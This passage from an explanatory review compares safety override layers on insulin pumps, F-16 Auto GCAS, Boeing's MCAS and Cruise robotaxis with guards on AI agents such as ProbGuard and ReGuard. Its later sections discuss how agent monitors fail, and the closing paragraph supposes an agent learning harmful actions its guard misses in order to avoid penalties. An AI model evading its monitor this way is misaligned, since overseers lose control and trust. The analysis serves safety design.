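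A later version took up 11 kilobytes, down from about 3,500. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) reviews a pilot by Pryor and colleagues in which six adults used it at home for a week. When the researchers compared the two versions on past data, 99% of its doses were within 0.032 units of the original algorithm's, and none differed when glucose was below 70 mg/dL. By the clinicians' rule of thumb, a 0.032-unit difference changes glucose by just over 1 mg/dL for someone like the average PROLOG participant.

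That check is a major advantage of imitation, because the original algorithm supplies a correct answer for every situation. Still, 1% of doses have larger differences, or about three a day if the system doses every five minutes. A fixed cap on each dose would limit the damage. Small errors could also add up if they were all in the same direction. Twelve extra doses of 0.032 units in an hour would total 0.38 units, enough to lower the same person's glucose by about 15 mg/dL.

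The network is part of a larger system called AIDANET. Close Concerns' *ATTD (Advanced Technologies and Treatments in Diabetes) 2026* (2026) lists two more data-driven parts of the system in its report on Marc Breton's talk at a March conference. One detects patterns that look like meals and doses insulin for them, and the other adjusts dosing to the user's recent results. Breton said the system keeps the core safety protections of existing closed-loop algorithms.

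In a trial at three centers, 34 adolescents and adults used AIDANET for a week without meal boluses, after five supervised days in a hotel. The researchers compared this with a week of the participants' usual closed-loop treatment. The trial met its main goal of showing that average glucose with AIDANET was not worse by more than 10 mg/dL. This is good evidence that the complete system can manage without announced meals for a week. The trial cannot show how much the protections contributed, because everyone who used AIDANET had them.

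### Reinforcement learning in patients

Developers use reinforcement learning to find better doses than an existing algorithm gives, so they cannot check the result just by measuring how closely it matches that algorithm. UVA School of Medicine's *New UVA Clinical Trial Explores AI-Powered Insulin Delivery for Better Diabetes Care* (2025) announced a three-week, 16-adult trial of a reinforcement-learning module added to AIDANET. The module, called a bolus priming system, helps deliver insulin without input from the user. The rest of AIDANET stays in place around it.

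The plan increased the risk gradually. Participants would spend a week at home on standard AIDANET, then use both versions for 18 hours each under supervision, and finally take the new version home with remote monitoring. A larger trial is meant to follow. AI Analytics' *Effectiveness of Artificial-Intelligence (AI) Bolus Priming* (2026), a copy of the trial's registration, lists a target of 50 participants and a planned finish in April 2027. The announcement and the registration describe plans, so neither shows whether the learned module improves on AIDANET alone.

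The FDA allowed the first trial partly on the basis of computer simulations. According to *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, the agency accepted the UVA/Padova simulator as a substitute for animal tests of closed-loop algorithms as early as 2008. The simulator's virtual population had 300 members, spread evenly across children, adolescents and adults. Developers can simulate thousands of dangerous days without hurting anyone. But if they train a controller and test its safety layer in the same simulator, both the training and the test will omit whatever the simulator omits.

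In hospitals, learned systems have suggested or adjusted doses at a slower pace. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* reports a trial in 16 people whose average daily glucose fell from 200 to 155 mg/dL. Nobody had severe hypoglycemia. The trial had no comparison group, so closer attention from the trial team could account for part of the fall.

Rodrigues and colleagues describe a stronger trial, by Ying and colleagues, in which a machine-learning system recommended insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes over five days. Time in range was 76.4% with the system and 73.6% with senior endocrinologists, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Doctors acted as the override layer and accepted 98.9% of the recommendations. This suggests that they found most of the doses reasonable, but it is weak evidence of whether they would have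 caught a bad one, especially after approving many good ones in a row.

*A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* describes an insulin dosing system trained on the records of 5,228 patients. In an internal test, its average dosing error was 0.9 units, compared with 1.97 for clinicians. In a separate external group, its error rose to 1.90 units and the clinicians' to 2.24, so the system still did better, but by a much smaller margin. This fits the drop on new patients that Kwon and colleagues found in simulation, even though this system learned from thousands of real patients instead of one simulated patient.

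There is still little randomized evidence. Rodrigues and colleagues searched the literature up to July 2026 and found seven trials of AI-assisted insulin dosing, none with an increase in severe hypoglycemia or ketoacidosis. The trials differed too much to combine, and because they were small and short, the lack of an increase in these rare harms is only mildly reassuring.

### Other designs with a fixed limit

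Developers of newer learned controllers often add a separate safety mechanism, though they have mostly tested the combination in simulation. *A safe-enhanced fully closed-loop artificial pancreas controller based on deep reinforcement learning* (Zhao, Chaw and colleagues, 2025) uses one mechanism to steer the controller towards safe doses in advance and another to correct doses afterwards. Rare corrections would be a sign that the steering worked. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* combines reinforcement learning with model-predictive control and a limiter.

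In *Interpretable Language Model for Closed-Loop Type 1 Diabetes Control*, Sarkar (2026) tested language models for dosing insulin in the UVA/Padova simulator and reported 73.5% time in range. A formal safety check guards against hallucinations, or made-up outputs. A language model can give a fluent explanation for a badly wrong dose, so the limit on the dose should not depend on the explanation.

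MiniMed's commercial Vivera algorithm detects meals that the user has not announced and estimates how much carbohydrate still needs insulin. According to Close Concerns, it uses a four-hour glucose forecast to find the largest bolus that keeps predicted glucose near its target. For example, if the forecast without a bolus is 220 mg/dL, the target is 120 mg/dL, and one unit lowers glucose by 50 mg/dL, the largest acceptable bolus is 2 units, even if the dose based on the meal estimate is higher.

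Unlike PLGS, this check happens before delivery and looks ahead for about as long as insulin acts. But a four-hour forecast depends heavily on the estimated meal. If the algorithm mistook the recovery from a compression low for a meal, the forecast would include food nobody had eaten, and the check could approve a dangerous dose. A fixed cap on automatic meal boluses would still limit that dose.

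### What US rules require

The FDA classifies software of this kind as an "interoperable automated glycemic controller" under 21 CFR 862.1356, a category it created when it authorized Control-IQ. Manufacturers must provide clinical data that represent the intended users, show that the controller communicates securely and reliably with the sensor and pump, and trace every identified hazard to a tested control. The rule does not prohibit learned controllers or require a separate override layer.

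The tracing requirement favors simple safety logic. *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* also argues that this logic must remain auditable and traceable for a device to win approval. An engineer can trace a fixed rule to the line of code that stops insulin and the test that exercises it, whereas the evidence for a network has to come mostly from its performance across many cases.

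Manufacturers normally need a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That would be slow for an algorithm they retrain often. A law passed in December 2022 lets the FDA approve a "predetermined change control plan" in advance. In its December 2024 guidance for devices with AI, the agency asks manufacturers to describe the changes they intend to make, how they will develop and test each one, and what risks the changes could bring. They can then make those changes without another submission, as long as they stay within the plan.

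This suits periodic retraining with fixed tests much better than a controller that rewrites itself without limits. It also makes the choice of test patients very important. Kwon and colleagues' controllers would have passed a test on their training patients and failed on others, so a plan should require testing each new version on people whose data were not used in training. Keeping the override layer unchanged would make the versions easier to compare, but the manufacturer would still need to test the controller and layer together, because a new controller may react differently when the layer blocks its doses.

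### Should the safety layer learn too?

The first argument for a fixed layer is that it can be checked. A Basal-IQ forecast depends on at most four recent sensor readings. If each can be any whole number from 40 to 400, there are about 17 billion combinations, and a computer could test every one. Kwon and colleagues' forecaster has 389,500 trained parameters and uses a history of eight measurements and the controller's actions. Nobody could test all of its possible inputs. Still, even a rule whose behavior is known exactly can do the wrong thing, as when Basal-IQ ignores insulin on board.

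A fixed layer also stays the same when engineers retrain the controller. A learned forecaster can too, if its makers freeze it after testing. Kwon and colleagues' forecaster is only partly frozen because it reweights its components for each patient. A night of compression lows could therefore distort its later forecasts, whereas a bad reading stops affecting Basal-IQ within about 20 minutes.

The strongest reason to use a hand-written rule for the override layer, rather than a learned one, is that it should fail differently from the controller. In the simulation, the controllers and the forecaster learned from the same virtual physiology, so if that physiology understated the effect of exercise, both could make the same mistake. The forecaster's training data also came from a controller trained with one of the eight algorithms, and that controller may seldom have chosen the doses that another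 would favor. A hand-written rule avoids these training problems, but a false reading from a shared sensor could still affect both the rule and the controller.

The argument for learning is that because people differ, a forecast that accounts for this should block fewer good doses. The shield's gains in time in range partly support this, but much of its advantage over a suspend rule may come from including the proposed bolus and the insulin on board in its forecast. Hand-written equations can include both too, and the safety supervision module from Patek's group includes insulin on board. A fair comparison would give a learned forecaster and a fixed equation the same inputs, limits and power to refuse doses, then test both on new patients. Until someone runs this comparison, the small benefit from personalization is a weak reason to give up a layer that engineers can fully check.

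In Kwon and colleagues' tests, runs took 84 to 434 seconds with the predictive shield and 25 to 34 seconds with the rule-based one. A pump could probably tolerate the slower method because it has five minutes between decisions, although its processor and battery are much smaller than a server's. The same method might be too slow for a machine that has to decide many times a second.

A designer can also combine a learned forecaster with a fixed limit and have the pump deliver the smallest dose that the controller, forecaster or limit allows. If the controller sets a dose of 3 units, the forecaster allows 2 and the fixed limit is 2.5, the pump delivers 2. If the forecaster fails and allows all 3, the fixed limit still holds the dose to 2.5. If the forecaster wrongly blocks all insulin, the person could go without it for hours, so the system needs a cap on how long the forecaster can block delivery,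 like the one in Basal-IQ.

When the safety layer withholds insulin, glucose may end up higher than it would have been. A controller that adapts based only on glucose readings could then increase its doses as if they had been too small, which would make the layer step in more often. The controller should therefore receive the dose that the pump actually delivered, and engineers could exclude overridden periods from the data it learns from.

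Researchers could measure this by randomly switching the layer on or off above the same learned controller, as Maahs and colleagues did each night with a preset program. For safety, the experiment would have to begin in simulation or under close supervision, and it would need to last long enough for the controller to adapt.

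## Similar overrides on aircraft, cars and AI agents

An insulin pump can usually withhold insulin for an hour or two without doing harm. A fighter jet heading for the ground can't stop, so its override layer has to fly it somewhere safe. A driverless car can stop, but what it does next may still injure someone. Pausing a software agent is harmless in some jobs and damaging in others.

### A fighter jet that pulls up by itself

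In September 2014 the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). It prevents crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, often after becoming disoriented or losing consciousness. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, such crashes cause 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths.

The system works in four steps:

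1. It compares the aircraft's position with a digital map of the terrain.
2. It forecasts the aircraft's path and works out whether an escape maneuver would still clear the ground.
3. At the last moment when the maneuver would work, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity.
4. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, it returns control to the pilot.

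The second step is a recoverability test, which Basal-IQ lacks. Suppose a jet dives at an angle γ with constant speed v and pulls up at n times gravity. Ignoring the time it takes to roll level, the height it loses is

height lost = (v² / g) × ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

At 200 meters per second and 5 g, a jet loses about 290 meters of altitude pulling out of a 45-degree dive and about 770 meters pulling out of an 80-degree dive. At a height of 500 meters, it can recover only from the 45-degree dive. A fixed height limit would therefore be a poor rule, for the same reason that a glucose limit that ignores insulin on board works poorly.

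Auto GCAS acts much later than PLGS. Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, lists the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* also ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. This order suits fighter aircraft because their pilots fly low on purpose, and an unexpected 5 g climb could be dangerous in close formation.

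Auto GCAS waits so long to intervene that it can't correct gently. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a nuisance-free intervention as "timely and aggressive", with the largest command the aircraft allows. PLGS can act early because a false suspension does so little harm. Auto GCAS would be unusable if it intervened several times a day, as Basal-IQ does.

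The evidence that Auto GCAS saves lives is strong. In one case Shapiro describes, a student lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g and fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet. He was less than four seconds from impact when the aircraft rolled upright and climbed. An unconscious pilot in a steep dive would almost certainly have died, whereas many people whose pumps suspend insulin would not have had low glucose even without the suspension.

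Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because its count is earlier. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these crashes. A count of saves can't confirm that estimate because it excludes the crashes the system failed to prevent.

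Before the system entered service, testers recorded 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. If those tests were a fair sample of real use, the failure rate is probably below about one in 560. Engineers could run this many tests because they can trigger the maneuver on purpose in a safe place.

Auto GCAS can still fail along with the aircraft it protects. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* covers an F-16 that crashed near Osan Air Base in South Korea on May 6, 2023. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the aircraft developed a partial electrical fault 11 seconds after takeoff. In less than 30 seconds, essential systems began to fail, including Auto GCAS and the navigation system that shows the pilot the horizon. The pilot therefore lost the override when he most needed it. A phone app could similarly disable a pump's suspend rule by draining the battery.

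### MCAS and the single sensor

Boeing's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) could also act against the pilot, but it relied on one sensor. Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s when its nose was high. The sensor, a small vane on the side of the fuselage, measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that angle was too large, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down.

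On October 29, 2018, the left vane on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down, and the pilots repeatedly brought it back up until they lost control. All 189 people on board died. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated the vane. On March 10, 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died.

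Both aircraft had a second vane, but MCAS did not compare the two. Basal-IQ has only one sensor, but a false reading does far less harm there because the pump can only withhold insulin, while MCAS could add a powerful command and push an aircraft that was flying normally into a dive. The pump's time cap also limits the total effect of a stuck sensor. MCAS had a limit on each activation but could activate again five seconds after the pilots had corrected the previous one.

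Boeing's redesign fixed both problems. MCAS now compares the readings from the two vanes and stays off if they disagree. It acts only once each time the angle becomes too large, and it can't push the nose down harder than the pilots can pull it up. A disagreement doesn't show which vane is wrong, but that matters little because the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS.

### A safe stop that became a second injury

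On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. According to the chronology Cruise gave NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise designed this maneuver to minimize safety risks and disruption after a crash, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. Pulling over is often sensible because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another collision. But in this case the software mistook the impact for one from the side. An NHTSA summary quotes Cruise as saying the problem could occur when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of the car.

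PLGS rarely needs to diagnose why glucose is falling, because withholding insulin usually helps whether the cause is exercise, a missed meal or a high basal rate. Cruise's software had to choose between staying still and pulling over, and the right choice depended on what the car had hit. A designer who gives an override layer several backup actions also has to make sure it can choose the right one.

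Cruise paused its driverless fleet on October 26 and recalled the software on all 950 cars. Fortune (2023) reported that after the update the cars would remain stationary in similar cases. Staying still is a good response when a person is under the car, but it would be a poor rule on a railway crossing.

TFLcar's *Cruise Launches Recall for 950 Robotaxis After Pedestrian Accident* reports Cruise's estimate that a similar event would recur every 10 million to 100 million miles. If each of the 950 cars drove 100 miles a day, the fleet would cover 10 million miles in about 15 weeks and 100 million in nearly three years. Ordinary test driving could easily miss such a rare failure, so testers need to stage unusual collisions and check what the backup action does in each.

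### Forecasting what an AI agent will do

AI agents are programs, usually built around a language model, that carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing, buying or running code. Most guards on them check one action at a time against a rule. *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) describes a system, originally called Pro2Guard, that forecasts whether a whole sequence of actions is likely to cause problems.

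ProbGuard reduces each situation to a few true-or-false facts. For a household robot, these could be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. The developers then record the agent at work and count how often it moves from one combination of facts to another. These counts form a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each possible next state depends only on the current state.

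Suppose a robot is in the kitchen with the stove on. The records show that it turns the stove off 70% of the time and leaves the room with the stove on 30% of the time. Once out of the room, it comes back in time in 80% of cases and stays away too long in 20%. If h is the chance of eventual danger from the kitchen and g is the chance from outside it, then

h = 0.3 × g

g = 0.2 + 0.8 × h

Solving these equations gives a risk of about 8% in the kitchen and 26% outside it, so the chance of staying safe is about 92% and 74% respectively. With a minimum of 90%, ProbGuard would do nothing while the robot was in the kitchen and intervene as soon as it left.

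The researchers tested the system on simulated household tasks with an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. ProbGuard stopped the task or added a warning to the prompt so that the agent could change its plan.

| Response when the forecast is too low | Required chance of staying safe | Unsafe behavior | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | none | 40.6% | 59.4% |
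| Stop | 30% | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 50% | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 70% | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 90% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent | 90% | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest stop rule prevented unsafe behavior in about 38 of every 100 tasks, but the agent also completed 49 fewer tasks. Warning the agent so it could correct itself prevented 27 unsafe outcomes, and the agent completed 12 fewer tasks. For this agent, warnings did better on both measures than stopping at the moderately cautious 50% limit. But a warning offers little protection if the agent ignores it, whereas a pump can stop delivering insulin regardless of the controller's commands.

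Wang and Wei also tested the forecasts on Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At a limit of 30%, ProbGuard raised no false alarms on safe drives, and its earliest warning came 15.84 seconds before a traffic violation or collision. But three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead. One collision warning came 0.34 seconds ahead, while a car that brakes at 8 meters per second squared needs 1.25 seconds to stop from 10 meters per second.

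A limit of 70% gave at least 13 seconds' warning in six of the seven scenarios, but it also flagged every safe drive. Even the 50% limit flagged 75% of them. Designers face the same trade-off when they lengthen the forecast in PLGS, but a false alarm there withholds a few minutes of basal insulin, while one from ProbGuard would interrupt a drive.

The forecasts also lack a strong guarantee. The researchers used 30 recorded runs for each scenario. They calculate that the driving tests would need 185 to 1,016 runs to certify the predicted risk to within ten percentage points with 95% confidence, even for the weaker of two guarantees. More runs wouldn't help if the chosen facts left out something important, as Basal-IQ leaves out insulin on board. For instance, if the robot had put a pan of oil on the stove earlier, the model would need a fact that records this.

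ProbGuard's forecast depends on the agent's behavior as well as its surroundings. If the developers replaced GPT-4o-mini with a newer model, the old counts could be wrong even if the kitchen stayed the same, so they would need to record the new agent before relying on the forecast. Basal-IQ doesn't have this problem because it extrapolates from glucose readings and uses no model of the controller.

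### Steering an agent back to safety

A guard that refuses an action may still leave the agent in danger. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that refuses to steer a fast car approaching an obstacle. Its guardrail, ReGuard, replaces the dangerous action with a safer one.

ReGuard estimates the smallest safety margin that the system would reach if it did everything possible to avoid failure:

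V = the highest value that any strategy can achieve for the smallest future margin

For a car, the margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle. A car traveling at 30 meters per second, 40 meters from a wall, has a margin of 40 meters now but needs 56 meters to brake. If it can't steer around the wall, V is negative and a crash is unavoidable. ReGuard estimates V for each action the agent proposes. If the estimate is positive, it allows the action; otherwise, it uses its own recovery strategy.

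This is the recoverability condition behind the Simplex architecture, except that ReGuard learns both the test and the backup. The researchers trained a small language model by trial and error in a simulator, where it received a text description of the car's surroundings. When its recovery strategy steered for the whole drive, 77.3% of drives reached the goal safely and 18.8% failed. GPT-5, with little time to reason, succeeded in 39.5% of drives, and a controller with exact information about the simulated world succeeded in 85.2%.

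Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard, without retraining it, to protect three driving agents of different sizes, and it raised the success rate of all three. A guard that could only stop the car had the fewest crashes because the simulation ended when it intervened, whereas a real car at speed would have kept moving. Its success rate was no better than that of the unprotected agents.

Adding a good recovery strategy to that guard did not help much either. The guard was trained to recognize actions that caused a crash on the next step, so it often intervened after a crash had become unavoidable. Designers therefore need to develop the forecast and the backup action together. Auto GCAS does this by calculating when its pull-up would stop working.

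ReGuard's test of recoverability is still unreliable. When a proposed action would leave the car in a state from which ReGuard's own strategy could not recover, the guardrail detected this only 56% of the time and passed the other 44% of such actions as safe. These are the errors that matter most, and they are so frequent that the guardrail can reduce accidents but can't guarantee safety.

The researchers also tested ReGuard on a shopping agent with a $50 budget. The agent could remove at most five items before checkout, so it had to choose the right ones. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, and ReGuard's base model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to show much, but the task is useful because an agent that stopped with too much in the cart would still be over budget at checkout.

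In a third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a simulated driver. It cut failures from 54.7% to 25.4% when the driver was cooperative, and from 67.8% to 57.1% when the driver listened only to urgent advice. Like a pump alarm, a backup action that works through a person depends on how that person responds. ReGuard also intervened at 62% of steps with the cooperative driver and 72% with the other, which is closer to constant supervision than to an occasional override. The researchers had told it which way to steer, so the test measured persuasion more than judgment.

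### Can a number track the danger?

PLGS works partly because one number, glucose, tracks the danger closely. Height above the terrain does the same for Auto GCAS, and so does distance to an obstacle for a car. Some software agents have equally good measures. A guard can check how much money an agent has spent, how many files it is about to delete or whether it is sending data outside the company.

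Many other harms, such as a misleading email or a subtle security flaw in code, have no such measure. A designer could train a model to score these risks, but the score would be an estimate of the danger rather than a measurement. ProbGuard relies on experts to define the unsafe states. Describing the states took about 200 lines of code for household tasks and 250 for driving. That is manageable for a narrow job, but defining the states is much harder for an agent that can do almost anything on a computer.

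PLGS is therefore a better model for limiting specific quantities than for judging whether an agent is behaving well in general. A spending cap is easy to define and test, but a rule against causing financial harm would need to cover bad contracts, missed payments and many other harms that do not show up in today's balance.

### Is there time to act?

Glucose usually takes many minutes to fall, but an agent can send a message or delete a database in one step. A trend gives no warning of such actions, so the guard has to check them before they happen, as with a surplus bolus.

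Forecasting is more useful when danger builds over several steps, as with the unattended stove or a slowly growing bill. The calculation is usually fast enough. In the household tests, ProbGuard took less than 50 milliseconds per decision using results stored in advance, and a language model usually takes much longer to choose an action.

False alarms are a bigger problem because real danger is usually rare. Suppose one task in 1,000 is heading for serious harm, and a guard catches every dangerous task but also flags 1% of safe ones. It would stop about ten safe tasks for every dangerous one. That could be acceptable if each stop took a few seconds to review, but not if it ruined an hour of work. Users would also have good reason to start approving every flagged task, which would remove the protection.

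### How long can an agent safely wait?

Software agents often meet this condition better than cars or aircraft. An agent drafting a report can usually pause for hours, and one about to make a payment can often wait for a person to approve it. In such cases a simple stop is a good backup, perhaps even better than in a pump.

Whether it is safe to pause an agent depends on the task and can change from one step to the next. An agent moving customer records between two databases may leave some missing if it stops halfway. One managing a server during an attack may do more harm by waiting than by making an imperfect repair. Designers can reduce the danger of stopping halfway by dividing work into steps that either finish completely or leave everything unchanged. The guard should then stop the agent between steps whenever it can.

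Some jobs will still need a recovery action, such as restoring a backup or closing a network connection. Engineers should test these actions as thoroughly as the Air Force tested the F-16's pull-up, including when the guard has misidentified the problem. The Cruise collision shows that the usual safe action isn't safe in every situation. If no available action is safe, the agent shouldn't start the job without close supervision.

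### Does the guard have its own source of information?

An advantage of the original PLGS pumps was that a false glucose reading could affect only the suspend rule, because the preset program did not use the sensor. In a closed-loop pump, one bad reading can affect both the controller and the safety layer.

Most guards on AI agents are closer to the closed-loop pump, because they rely on the same kind of input as the system they check. In the driving tests, ProbGuard relies on the same perception software that Apollo uses to plan its route. If that software fails to detect a cyclist, the cyclist is missing from both Apollo's plan and ProbGuard's forecast. ReGuard, like the agent, reads a text description of the world. If a shopping site displays a false price, both the agent and ReGuard could accept it.

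In some cases, a second source of data is fairly easy to add in software. A guard on a shopping agent could get the balance from the bank and the final price from the payment system, instead of relying on the web page. It could also run on a separate computer with permissions that the agent can't change. This would protect against the kind of shared failure that disabled Auto GCAS at Osan. For harms that are hard to measure clearly, a second language model may help, but two models trained on similar data could easily make the same mistake.

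### Controllers that learn to lean on the layer

Unlike a preset insulin program, a controller that trains with an override layer in place learns from what happens after each intervention. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 controllers and found that they sometimes came to depend on such a layer.

Controllers depended on the layer most clearly in a simulated task where one spacecraft had to dock with another in two dimensions. Those trained with the layer succeeded 92% of the time with it on and 34% with it off. On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, they succeeded every time with or without it. The result also varied with the random numbers used to start training, so a developer can't assume that a controller doesn't depend on the layer just because an earlier version didn't.

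Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, found a similar effect in a simulated drone that had to fly a figure eight, with a maximum score of 250. They used a safety filter, an override layer that changes a dangerous command as little as possible. Some controllers also lost points during training whenever the filter corrected them.

| How the controller trained | Average score with the filter on | Average score with the filter off |
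|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 200 | 222 |
| With the filter, very small penalty for corrections | 213 | 11 |
| With the filter, small penalty | 214 | 31 |
| With the filter, larger penalty | 211 | 211 |
| With the filter, very large penalty | 202 | 202 |

Training with the filter improved the score by up to 7% as long as the filter stayed on, which gives developers a reason to train this way. With a small penalty, the controller could barely function without the filter. A larger penalty kept the score from dropping when the filter was off, but every controller still broke safety limits in that condition, so a good score was not evidence that the controller had learned to be safe.

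Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, explain how a robot comes to depend on its safety filter. If the robot proposes to drive toward a wall at 3, 4 or 5 meters per second, and the filter cuts each command to 1, all three proposals lead to the same result and reward. Training therefore doesn't teach the robot to prefer the slowest. The filter also keeps the robot away from near-collisions, so the robot never learns how to get out of one.

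In the researchers' hardest test, three simulated robots had to cross an area with four obstacles. Robots trained with a filter by a standard method collided in 98.3% of trials once the researchers removed the filter. When the robots learned only from the commands that the filter had let through, the collision rate fell to 8%. The researchers then added invented near-collisions to the training and taught the robots to copy the filter's response. This eliminated collisions in that test, but groups of 16 robots still collided in 7% of trials.

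A controller trained with a filter can learn to work without it, at least in a well-defined task. *CBF-RL* (2025) reports that a humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs and avoided obstacles with the filter removed. But when Gadipudi and colleagues applied the method to groups of three simulated robots with realistic momentum, the robots collided in 23% to 67% of trials. Success with one robot is therefore weak evidence that the same training will work for a group.

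Other researchers argue that the layer should stay on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training inside a filter does not reduce final performance if the filter blocks every violation, interferes no more than necessary and remains in place. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that a robot learns to "cooperate with the filter". *FAITH* (2026) keeps safety out of the task reward and lets the controller adapt to the filter's interventions.

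The proof is sound, but its conditions are hard to meet. If the layer stopped working when it lost its sensor, as Basal-IQ does, a controller that depended on the layer would be left in control under the conditions where it performed worst. This strengthens the case for falling back on a simple program instead. Developers should also test the controller with the layer off, in a simulator where failures can't hurt anyone.

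These experiments used drones, spacecraft and robots, so they don't prove that language-model agents will develop the same dependence. ProbGuard and ReGuard don't settle the question, because their developers added them to agents that were already trained. But companies could easily create the conditions for dependence by training new agents on records of work done with a guard in place. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a system trained with a filter may come to rely on it, and recommends learning from the action that was executed rather than the one the system proposed. For an AI agent, that would mean recording both the proposed action and the executed one.

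Penalizing an agent for every intervention is riskier than it looks in the drone experiment. The drone's filter checked clear physical limits, so the main way to avoid a penalty was to fly within them. A guard on an AI agent may judge messages or plans and miss some dangerous ones. The agent could then avoid the penalty by behaving safely or by finding harmful actions that the guard doesn't recognize. Before using such a penalty, developers would need a test of harm that isn't used in training.
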